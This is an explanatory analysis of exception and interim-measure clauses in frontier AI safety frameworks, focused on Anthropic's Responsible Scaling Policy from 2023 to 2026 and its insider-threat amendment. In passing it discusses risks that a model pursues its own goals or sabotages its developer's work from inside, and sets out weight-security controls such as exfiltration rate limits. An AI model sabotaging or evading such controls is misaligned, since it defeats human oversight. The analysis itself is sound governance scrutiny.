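# Clauses that let AI developers proceed when required safeguards are not ready

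## What these clauses do and how to read them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will find and reduce the most severe risks of its models, such as help with making biological weapons or with attacks on critical infrastructure. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had one by December 2025. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Roughly, they all require protections to be in place before release. Some also contain exception clauses, which let the developer go ahead while one of those protections is missing.

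### From threshold to halt

The developer first names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protections, called required safeguards. A common threshold is the ability to help a person with only basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The developer tests its models for such abilities, usually before release and sometimes during training. Some required safeguards are security measures, which protect the model's weights (the file of numbers needed to run a copy) from theft. Others limit what users can get out of the model by filtering questions and answers, training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts, and giving access only to vetted customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the usual name for this arrangement, "if-then commitments".

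*Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, separates two thresholds that apply in sequence. The first is whether the model could enable extreme harm without added protections. The second is whether the risk that remains after the developer adds protections is acceptable for releasing the model or training it further. Exception clauses matter mostly at the second threshold, when the developer has already accepted that the model needs protections and the dispute is over whether the available ones are sufficient.

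If it is inadequate, a halt commitment should apply, meaning a promise to stop training, storing or deploying a model while its required safeguards are missing. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. By METR's lists, only six companies had both, and Cohere had neither. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve companies on how firm the promise was. Four received the best mark, 50%, and the other eight got 25% or less. The two results are compatible, since METR recorded only whether a framework had such conditions, while Stelling and colleagues marked down phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". They graded only published text, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse than its mark. Both sets of figures describe Anthropic's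 policy as it stood before February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

### The promise at Seoul

Most of these frameworks follow from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. By METR's count, four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework defining the thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated.

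The passage on halting in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, has two parts. First, companies will have processes under which they further develop and deploy a model only if "they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Second, "in the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. The second part drew the attention. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks until the companies can make them safe, and added that regulation would have to accompany a voluntary commitment.

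The promise leaves a lot to the company that makes it. The company sets the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" (including its home government "as appropriate"), and judges whether the remaining risk is below them. The commitments are voluntary, and breaking them carries no penalty. The test is the level of risk, and no specific safeguards are required. Suppose a developer's filter will be ready in six weeks. It isn't true that mitigations *cannot* be applied, so the promise for extreme cases arguably doesn't apply yet. The more ordinary promise does, so the developer should wait the six weeks unless something else keeps the risk down in the meantime.

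In December 2025, the index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a later joint pledge at the White House in September 2026. It focuses instead on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026).

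### Why a rule might need an exception

Suppose a framework requires thirty safeguards, and one of them, a system that logs every access to the model's weights, fails and will take nine days to repair. If the rule has no exceptions, the developer must either withdraw the model from every customer for nine days or break the rule and keep quiet. Yet the defect might add almost no risk if a colleague watches each access in the meantime. Many companies would probably keep operating in secret, which would harm the public and weaken the rule, because nobody outside would hear of the fault, nobody would set a date for the repair, and staff would conclude that safety rules can be ignored when following them costs money. An exception clause lets the developer keep operating openly, under conditions it wrote down before it knew which safeguard would fail.

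AI developers have another reason, which is that they write rules for abilities no model has yet and may turn out to have required the wrong thing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that, where good advance commitments are hard to specify, a framework can fix the outcome and leave the means open by relying on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Stelling and colleagues also report the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. Presumably, if admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means shutting it down, the people who run the tests will be under pressure to find that it hasn't.

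None of this shows that any particular exception is good. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic, but point out that it limits what outsiders can check before a risk materialises. The wording matters more now that California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, because a developer that acts within a broad exception has not violated the framework.

### Four ways to go ahead

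"Proceeding without a required safeguard" can mean at least four different things, which need different justifications. Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, has a framework that prohibits it from releasing a model that has crossed the biology threshold unless an automated filter screens every answer.

*Substitute something equivalent.* The filter works in English but not yet in other languages. Larkfield releases the model in English only, and trained staff check any conversation that switches language before the user gets a reply. To pass the equivalence test, these measures must keep the public as safe as the filter would have, and Larkfield claims they do. The staff checks are an interim measure if Larkfield plans to use them only until the filter is ready, and a compensating control if it plans to keep them indefinitely as another way to meet the same purpose.

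A marginal-risk clause lets a developer lower its safeguard requirement when its own release would add little risk to what others have already created. Suppose a rival releases an equally able model with no filter, and Larkfield drops its own filter because anyone with bad intentions will simply use the rival's model. Larkfield is claiming only that its release adds little risk, not that the public is as safe as before. The Frontier Model Forum notes that fixed standards could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, but it also warns of "risk creep". If ten releases in a row each raise the level of risk by 5%, the final level is about 63% higher than the first (1.05 to the tenth power is 1.63), though no developer raised it by more than 5% at a time. Whether such a clause fits the Seoul promise depends on how the company defined its threshold, because the Seoul text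 allows a threshold for either a fixed level of risk or *added* risk. The rival's release can bring Larkfield's model below a threshold for added risk, but not below a fixed level.

An emergency exception lets a developer proceed without a required safeguard on the grounds that following the rule would do more harm than breaking it. For example, a new virus is spreading, and a public health agency wants Larkfield's model tonight to help design a vaccine. The filter blocks this kind of work, so Larkfield switches it off for the agency. Larkfield can invoke the exception while admitting that the risk of misuse may well go up. Whether the exception is sound depends on who can declare the emergency and who can declare it over.

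*Amend the rule first.* Three weeks before the release, Larkfield publishes a new version of its framework in which the filter is "recommended". It then releases the model without one and has broken no rule. The Seoul text leaves room for this, since companies' approaches "may evolve" as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. Amendment is also common. METR's *Published company policies* has nine numbered versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Many such changes are surely improvements, but Stelling and colleagues followed xAI and Google DeepMind through one revision each and found that both had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell learning from backsliding, and they think this matters most when the revision comes close to a big release decision. Amendment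 is also the hardest of the four to notice, because a reader has to find the old version to compare the original requirement with what the developer did. When a developer uses a substitute, a marginal-risk clause or an emergency exception, that requirement is still in the framework.

### Eight questions for any clause

Most disputes about a particular clause come down to one of the following.

1. What triggers it? A sudden breakdown is one thing, and a safeguard that the developer never got round to building is another.
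2. What does it permit? Keeping a model in storage, using it inside the company, training it further and selling access to it carry different risks, and permission for one need not extend to the rest.
3. What standard must the substitute meet? "Equivalent", "adequate" and "reasonable" are a long way apart. Even a strict equivalence test is hard to apply if the original requirement has no number in it, and here the frameworks are weak: Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 10% for measurable deployment safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model.
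4. Who approves? It is usually senior management. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of gradings by an advocacy group, lists clear decision authority among the things that developers' frameworks sometimes lack.
5. Who is told, and when? The board, a regulator and the customers could each do something with the news, but mainly if it reaches them before the model goes out.
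6. How long does it last? Look for a date, and then for a right to extend it.
7. What is published? The bare fact that the developer used the exception is worth something. The reasons, and the evidence for the substitute, are worth much more.
8. What is the default action? This is what must happen if the conditions are not met or the time runs out.

Here is an invented clause to try them on.

> If a required safeguard is unavailable when a model crosses a capability threshold, the company may release the model with alternative measures that offer comparable protection, subject to approval by the Chief Safety Officer, who will inform the board. The measures may remain in place for 90 days and may be renewed. The company will describe them in its next public risk report.

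The company can trigger this clause itself by building a safeguard late, although the named officer, time limit and duty to publish make the clause look fairly strict. It applies when a safeguard is "unavailable", which covers a supplier's bankruptcy but also a safeguard the company decided not to pay for. The permission covers release but not further training, and if the missing safeguard is a security measure, it's unclear whether the company may even keep the weights on its servers.

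The standard is "comparable protection", which could mean comparable to what the missing safeguard would have given, making it an equivalence test. It could also mean comparable to what other companies offer, a looser reading that would make this a marginal-risk clause. One employee approves the decision. The board is told, possibly after the release, and cannot reverse the decision under this clause. No regulator or customer is told directly. The company publishes the decision with its next risk report, by which time the 90 days may be over.

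The weakest points are how long the exception lasts and what happens at the end. The company may renew the 90 days any number of times without a fresh test, so an interim measure can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The clause also has no default action, so it doesn't oblige the company to withdraw the model if the officer refuses to renew on day 90. Such an obligation may be elsewhere, for instance in a general halt commitment ten pages earlier, so it's worth reading the whole framework before concluding that there is none. A company could close the gap by adding one sentence saying that it may renew once, with the board's consent, and that it will withdraw the model within a week if the required safeguard is still missing on day 180.

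## Anthropic's interim-measures clause, 2023 to 2025

When Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, it promised to stop training if its protections fell behind its models, and it left itself few ways to avoid doing so. Thirteen months later it added a general exception clause, section 6.2, which stayed in the policy until the rewrite of February 2026. The clause sets a demanding test for substitute safeguards but includes very little procedure for deciding whether a substitute passes.

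### A pause with narrow exceptions

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. The policy required one set of measures to be ready before Anthropic trained such a model further and another before anyone used it. If Anthropic's ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

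In the blog post announcing the policy, Anthropic put this less firmly, writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the UK government, repeats the sentence almost word for word. The commitment is explicit in the policy itself.

The detailed rules were mostly strict. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and it aimed to set the tests to trigger about sixfold below the level of concern. A model that narrowly avoided triggering a test could therefore grow fourfold before the next one and still be below that level. If a test triggered and the measures weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff analysed the risk. If the test proved overcautious, training could resume after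 Anthropic wrote a better one and updated the policy. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic had to wait for the measures. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and executives would decide whether to delete them.

The clause was less strict for models already on sale. If Anthropic discovered that a model was more capable than its tests had shown, the company would stop deploying it to new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones. In an emergency, Anthropic would add the minimum safeguards needed for existing customers to keep using the model. It expected to have to withdraw a model only rarely.

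Version 1.0 also had an emergency exception. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if a "clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI could help prevent it. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would publish as much of its case as possible. Anthropic didn't specify who could declare the emergency over.

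Anthropic at first measured the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI systems, so a competitor's carelessness did not justify proceeding without the required safeguards. It explained in a footnote that counting other companies' language models would invite a "race to the bottom", but later reversed this position in another footnote.

### The clause arrives

By October 2024, a year into following its own rules, Anthropic had departed from their exact terms in four ways, all of which it judged to carry minimal risk. Its public update page (Anthropic 2026) lists them: it finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the prescribed autonomy tasks with others though its rules did not clearly allow this, left basic prompting techniques out of some tests, and in one subject used tests that weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic concluded, among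 other things, that its policies needed more flexibility.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 15 October 2024, contains both section 6.2 and a footnote on rivals, and their wording was the same in May 2025. The changelog describes the update as more flexible and details its most notable changes, but doesn't mention section 6.2 or the footnote. It does mention that Anthropic replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with descriptions of the result they should achieve, a change that made section 6.2 harder to check.

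In a LessWrong discussion that October, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commenter called the new clause "slightly worse than the old policy" and quoted the 2023 rule for models already on sale. The criticism seems half right. The 2023 rule stopped new sales automatically, and section 6.2 doesn't. But section 6.2 requires more of substitute safeguards than the 2023 rule's "minimum additional safeguards", and it specifies what Anthropic must do if no substitute is good enough.

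### What ASL-3 required by 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in effect from 14 May 2025, has two capability thresholds that require ASL-3 safeguards. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must then apply both the ASL-3 Deployment Standard and the ASL-3 Security Standard. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works entirely remotely. Anthropic must then apply the Security Standard and make a written case that it has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. If Anthropic can't show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed it.

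To meet the Deployment Standard, Anthropic must make its system robust to persistent attempts at misuse. It must build several layers of defence, quickly fix any jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards), and show through testing that skilled attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. It may give trusted users a version with fewer safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, offer "equivalent levels of assurance". The standard itself allows this compensating control, so Anthropic can use it indefinitely without invoking an exception.

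The Security Standard requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal its model weights, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not against governments that target the company specifically. Anthropic expected roughly 5 to 10% of its employees to work on this protection.

### Section 6.2 step by step

Suppose Anthropic wants to release a model and can't rule out that it has reached CBRN-3. The security measures are ready, but the classifiers (smaller AI models that screen questions and answers for weapons material) need another three weeks. Section 6.2 applies because Anthropic has determined that the model requires ASL-3 safeguards and the company is "unable to implement them immediately". It would also apply if the classifiers were late because nobody had started work on them.

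The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, may now approve interim measures. These must give "the same level of assurance as the relevant ASL-3 Standard" while being faster or simpler to put in place. Anthropic's examples for a released model are blocking responses, switching to a less capable model in a particular domain, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. Anthropic could refuse every advanced biology question for three weeks, which would frustrate many biologists but might well protect the public better than the classifiers would. Sending those questions to an older model would give similar protection and frustrate biologists less. More sensitive monitoring is harder to accept as equivalent, because unless it also blocks the answer, Anthropic learns of the misuse only after the user has received it.

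The clause's example of an interim measure for missing security is to keep the weights on an isolated network that has no other use and "meets the ASL-3 Standard". Because that network would already meet the standard, using it is closer to complying on a smaller scale than to an exception. Anthropic presumably couldn't serve many customers from it.

The two approvers then share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The approvers don't need either body's agreement and don't have to wait for a reply. The CEO and the officer also make the decision under section 4.3, the ordinary route to release, but Anthropic must write a report arguing that the safeguards meet the standard, and must share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the trust before it goes ahead. Section 6.2 doesn't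 require such a report, or require the approvers to share their plan before release. As written, the policy requires less paperwork to release a model with substitute safeguards than with the safeguards it originally required.

If interim measures can't control the risk, Anthropic must by default withdraw the model from its users and replace it with one below the threshold until the withdrawn model meets the Deployment Standard. If the model doesn't meet the Security Standard, Anthropic must by default delete the weights. The company wrote that these stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary" because interim protections were available.

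Under a separate rule for training, while a model needs the ASL-3 Security Standard and Anthropic hasn't met it, the company won't train another model that is equally or more capable. Staff monitor the new model during training and pause when its effective compute matches that of the earlier one. Footnote 13 adds that meeting the Security Standard alone is enough for training to continue, so a late deployment safeguard never slows the next model down. In the three-week example, where only the classifiers are missing, training doesn't stop. This makes some sense, since a model with no outside users can still be stolen but is much harder for outsiders to misuse.

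### Testing the wording

Anthropic describes the required level of interim protection in three ways. In the summary and the opening line of section 6.2, it promises to reduce interim risk to "acceptable levels". The interim measures must give the same level of assurance as the standard. The stronger restrictions apply if Anthropic can't "adequately mitigate risk". All three could mean the same thing, because Anthropic elsewhere describes the ASL-3 safeguards as the way to bring risk to acceptable levels.

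The two wordings can easily give different results in practice, though. Suppose a stopgap lets through twice as much risk each week as the classifiers would, and Anthropic uses it for three weeks. The total over a year is then about 6% higher than with the classifiers throughout (three extra weeks' worth on top of 52). An executive could reasonably call that acceptable, but the stopgap clearly fails the equivalence test. The stricter wording should probably take precedence, because it is the condition attached to the measures, while the softer wording describes the aim. The summary, however, omits the stricter wording.

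"Assurance" makes the test stricter still, because it suggests confidence backed by evidence. A filter built in a week may be as strong as one built over a year, but its engineers have had far less time to find out. Few quick substitutes would pass if the test were applied literally. However, the original standard has no numerical threshold. Anthropic states in a footnote that it hasn't fixed the hours, the level of access or the pass mark for the attacks its safeguards must survive, so the approvers have to judge whether a new measure is equivalent without a defined level to compare it with.

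This gives more weight to footnote 12, where Anthropic promises to choose the interim safeguards that "minimize changes to customer experience". The footnote covers only options that already satisfy the safety criteria, so it is formally a tie-breaker, and a sensible one. It would be harmless if the criterion were precise, but many options will appear to meet a vague criterion, and the footnote then favours the least disruptive. In the example above, that might mean more sensitive monitoring instead of a block on biology questions, even though the block leaves a much larger margin for error.

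The clause also sets no time limit on interim measures. They last until the ASL-3 safeguards are in place, and the approvers never have to renew them, even though Anthropic must re-approve its permanent ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year.

Anthropic also does not have to announce that it is using section 6.2. It promised to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deploys a model, and to notify a US government body if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection, but it could do both without mentioning an interim measure. It also promised periodic information about possible breaches and "other implementation challenges". A use of the clause would fit best under the latter, but Anthropic would have to disclose it only if it judged the use to be such a challenge, and by no fixed date.

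It's also unclear whether interim security measures end the pause on training. The pause lasts until Anthropic has "implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", and an interim measure is by definition something other than that standard. On that reading, which seems the better one, Anthropic could keep a dangerous model in an isolated network and still be barred from training its successor. Someone who wanted to resume training could argue that a measure giving the same assurance should have the same effect, or that Anthropic's own example is a network that "meets" the standard. The CEO or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would have to stop the training, would also decide whether the rule requires it, because footnote 16 has them settle any point that is unintentionally ambiguous. Anthropic aims to clarify such points in the next update.

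### If a rival goes first

Footnote 17 is a marginal-risk clause. It applies if another developer passes or is about to pass a capability threshold without measures equivalent to the required safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world. Because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

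In version 1.0, Anthropic refused to use competitors' models to justify its own. Version 2.2 still compares what attackers could do with Anthropic's model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023, so a rival's release can't bring a model back below the CBRN-3 threshold. Under footnote 17, however, a rival's release can reduce what Anthropic must do about a model above the threshold. Version 2.2 also drops the old emergency exception, which was much harder to trigger than footnote 17. The footnote doesn't require a rogue state, an imminent catastrophe or any way for Anthropic's model to help, and Anthropic would lobby the government about regulation instead of consulting it about the decision.

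Footnote 17 has a better procedure than section 6.2. Anthropic attached the footnote to its rule on policy changes, which suggests that the board would have to approve the lower safeguards after consulting the trust, and that Anthropic would publish them before they took effect. A public admission that the overall risk is serious would also be useful. The trigger is weak, because Anthropic would have to forecast whether a competitor's unreleased model is "on track to imminently pass" a threshold while wanting to release a model of its own. The footnote also sets no minimum for the lowered safeguards. OpenAI has a similar clause, so each company could in principle cite the other to justify lowering its safeguards. Anthropic gave other reasons for both of its 2025 amendments, and its update log records no use of the footnote.

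### Claude Opus 4 and the insider amendment

Anthropic first used ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed them and was acting as a precaution. A fuller report notes that the model clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tests for weapons work. It is debatable how voluntary the step was, since according to the announcement, Anthropic's policy requires the higher standard until the company has determined that a model is far enough below the threshold.

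Anthropic stated that it had implemented both standards. Classifiers screened questions and answers for weapons material, and a bounty programme paid people to find jailbreaks. More than 100 security controls protected the model weights, including a requirement that two people authorise access. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. In a hypothetical case where the weights took up a terabyte and the limit was ten megabytes a second, copying them out would take a thief about 28 hours, giving the security team time to notice. Anthropic called these limits "preliminary" and promised further work on them and on "more sophisticated insider threats".

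Eight days earlier, Anthropic had made the insider requirement easier to meet. Until 14 May, the only insiders it expressly excluded from the Security Standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a foreign government's control. Version 2.2 excludes all sophisticated insiders, and defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill, the standard covers a highly skilled hacker on the staff who lacks that access, as a "basic" risk, but not an engineer who can request an hour's access.

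On its update page, Anthropic calls this "a minor revision" to a footnote. In the changelog for version 2.2, it argues that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from many people using a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft. It adds that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights don't change the risk much. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic worried mainly about a model sabotaging the company's work from inside, which requires no theft.

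The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected the day after the release. In Greenblatt (2025), *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, he welcomed the new protections but argued that a company shouldn't quietly weaken a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. He noted that outsiders can't tell how many employees have the access in question, and that the number could be large if it includes everyone who works on the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. He also argued that the exclusion weakens protection against attackers who are still in scope, because criminal groups typically break in by taking over an employee's account. A thief might want the model for commercial reasons and then let it spread. A stolen model that can do a junior researcher's job could also speed up the work of a less careful developer, a danger that Anthropic's reasoning about sabotage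 omits.

Anthropic has a fair case on weapons, and Greenblatt was somewhat sympathetic to lighter security at CBRN-3. He also credited the company with explaining its changes and publishing a marked-up copy, and thought most other developers' policies were worse. His objection on research automation seems stronger than Anthropic's defence, but Anthropic activated the standard for Opus 4 because of weapons, so the mistake, if it was one, probably did little immediate harm. His point about hijacked accounts applies to both thresholds, and the changelog doesn't address it. Even a well-reasoned change looks bad when made eight days before the standard first applies to a release. If the old requirement was excessive for these threats, Anthropic could have noticed when it revised the policy in October 2024 or March 2025.

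In the March revision, version 2.1, Anthropic had also dropped its 2023 promise to define its tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, because it considered the promise needlessly complicated. As Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that May, the main version history didn't mention the removal, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. Anthropic replied that its policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. That was true, but the original promise had also covered the warning-sign tests, which were missing from the policy.

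### Was the clause ever used?

There is no public record that Anthropic ever approved interim measures under section 6.2. Its update log lists none, and the Opus 4 announcement describes both standards as in place. Anthropic did use the log to disclose breaches, such as tests that were three days late, so the lack of any entry on interim measures is mild evidence that it never used the clause. The evidence is only mild because using the clause properly would not have been a breach, so Anthropic may not have logged it.

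Greenblatt's suspicion was about the days before the amendment. If Anthropic already knew that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and its security met the new insider rule but not the old one, it would have been out of compliance until 14 May unless something else filled the gap. He listed several innocent explanations. Anthropic might have had temporary measures that met the old bar but cost too much to keep. A late security review might have found a weakness, which the company covered with temporary measures until it changed the rule. Or it might have decided that the model needed ASL-3 only after the amendment. Section 6.2 was meant for temporary measures, so the first two explanations could amount to an unannounced use of the clause. The clause probably wasn't used, but an outsider can't tell any of these explanations apart from a breach.

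If Anthropic couldn't meet the old insider requirement in May 2025, then under section 6.2 the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have needed a substitute that protected the weights from those employees equally well. On the stricter reading, training of comparable models would have stopped until the company met the original standard, and if no substitute was good enough, it would have had to delete the weights. The requirement would have stayed in the policy, and Anthropic would still have had to meet it. Amending the rule removed that obligation, so Anthropic didn't need a substitute and could continue training.

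An amendment gets more oversight than an exception under section 6.2. The board has to approve it after consulting the trust, and Anthropic has to publish the new text, with a record of the changes, before it takes effect. Section 6.2 requires none of this. Yet the amendment leaves the public with less protection and is less burdensome for the company. People bound by an exception clause with a strict equivalence test and a training pause will rarely use it if they can propose a lower requirement instead. Anthropic could have prevented this by providing that no reduction in a required safeguard applies to a model it has already begun to test. The old insider rule would then have covered Opus 4, and Anthropic would have had to meet it or use section 6.2.

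## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced the whole policy nine months after loosening the insider requirement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, has no interim-measures clause and few requirements strict enough to need one. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing and on a capability threshold that its models had probably not reached by August 2026.

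### What became of the old clauses

Anthropic opened version 2.2 of its policy by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 drops that sentence, along with the default actions of withdrawing a model without adequate safeguards and deleting its weights.

The rewrite also removed section 6.2, and the nearest successor is a reporting rule. Anthropic will either keep its safeguards as described in its new Risk Reports "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. It should also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that changes don't significantly raise the risk, but only if the changes are "ongoing (as opposed to temporary)", which presumably excludes a three-month gap in a safeguard. The rule has no equivalence test, named approver, time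 limit or default action. Unlike section 6.2, it requires Anthropic to publish noteworthy gaps.

Anthropic also deleted footnote 17, the marginal-risk clause, but built the new policy on that clause's reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic started from strong requirements and could lower them if a rival was careless. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic now starts from weaker requirements and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

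### What Anthropic will do alone

The new policy centres on a table of four capability thresholds. For each threshold, one column gives Anthropic's own plans and another gives what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the recommendations in the second column.

The two columns are closest for known chemical and biological weapons, where the threshold is much like the old CBRN-3. For these weapons, Anthropic will maintain its ASL-3 protections or replace them with "equally or more robust measures over time". This is roughly an equivalence test, and it applies whatever competitors do.

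At the next threshold, which covers help with *novel* weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and will share its analysis of the most likely threats with policymakers. The industry column goes further and includes security at roughly "RAND SL4", the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND. Williams and Freund describe this level as protection against theft by state-level attackers.

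The gap between Anthropic's plan and the industry column is even wider for automated R&D, meaning AI that can replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers. Anthropic's plan lists projects, such as ambitious security research and central logs of all its critical development work. Under the industry column, a developer would need a strong argument that no user, state-backed thief or malicious insider could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and its controls would have to bind even its CEO.

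The remaining threshold concerns models with enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work. Anthropic promises to report on these models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them.

Even the promise to maintain ASL-3 is weaker than it appears. According to a footnote, the company column only summarises commitments made elsewhere, and the closest matching rule there lets Anthropic depart from a described safeguard if it reports the change. If the ASL-3 security broke and took three months to repair, Anthropic would have failed to maintain it, but the policy doesn't specify what should happen next. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether the company would pause in such a case.

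### When Anthropic must delay

The two remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A. They apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated R&D threshold. Neither promise would apply to a model that could help design a new pathogen but couldn't automate research.

The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that none of its competitors is close to developing one. Anthropic will then "require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" and "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

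The second covers the case where competitors have caught up and are careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and will delay until it can.

| What Anthropic knows about competitors | Must it delay a highly capable model? | Until when? |
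|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Yes, if it lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | It has the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those at this level can make such an argument | Yes, if its own protections are weaker than theirs | It matches them |
| One of them can't make the argument | No | |
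| The evidence is unclear | No | |

When Anthropic is in the lead, it must delay if it can't make a strong case that the risk is *contained*, even if nobody has shown that the risk is high. The text sets no level of risk that triggers a delay. This is stricter than a promise to pause only when the risk is high, but the condition about automated R&D makes the promise much narrower.

The last two rows of the table matter most. One careless competitor close behind cancels both promises, however careful the others are. Under footnote 17, Anthropic would at least have had to lower its requirements openly, but now the requirement never arises. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to add the safeguards when in doubt. Under Appendix A, it has to wait only if it has clear or strong evidence, and it concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

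If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies proceeding partly by pointing to the risk that other developers create anyway, it must publish a comparison with competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays "a major role", both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. This gives the trust a veto, where previously it only had a right to be consulted. But the veto covers a report that appears every three to six months, which may not coincide with a release, and the executives who want to proceed will presumably be the first to judge whether the argument played a major role.

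### Four amendments in five months

In version 3.1, from 2 April 2026, Anthropic added to Appendix A that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic explained in its update log that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as it had been under version 3.0. A company doesn't need permission from its own voluntary policy to pause, so the addition puts no new condition on proceeding. It may still help in internal debates by making clear that the appendix doesn't list the only grounds for a pause.

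Version 3.2, from 29 April, lets the trust request an outside review of any Risk Report and requires the trust to approve the reviewers. Version 3.0 required a review only if the report covered a highly capable model and its public version left out information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. Of the amendments, this one does the most to let someone outside management check a decision to proceed. However, the trust can't block a release by requesting a review, and the review may be private. The reviewers get the report around the time the board does and have 30 days to comment, so a model could be on sale well before they finish.

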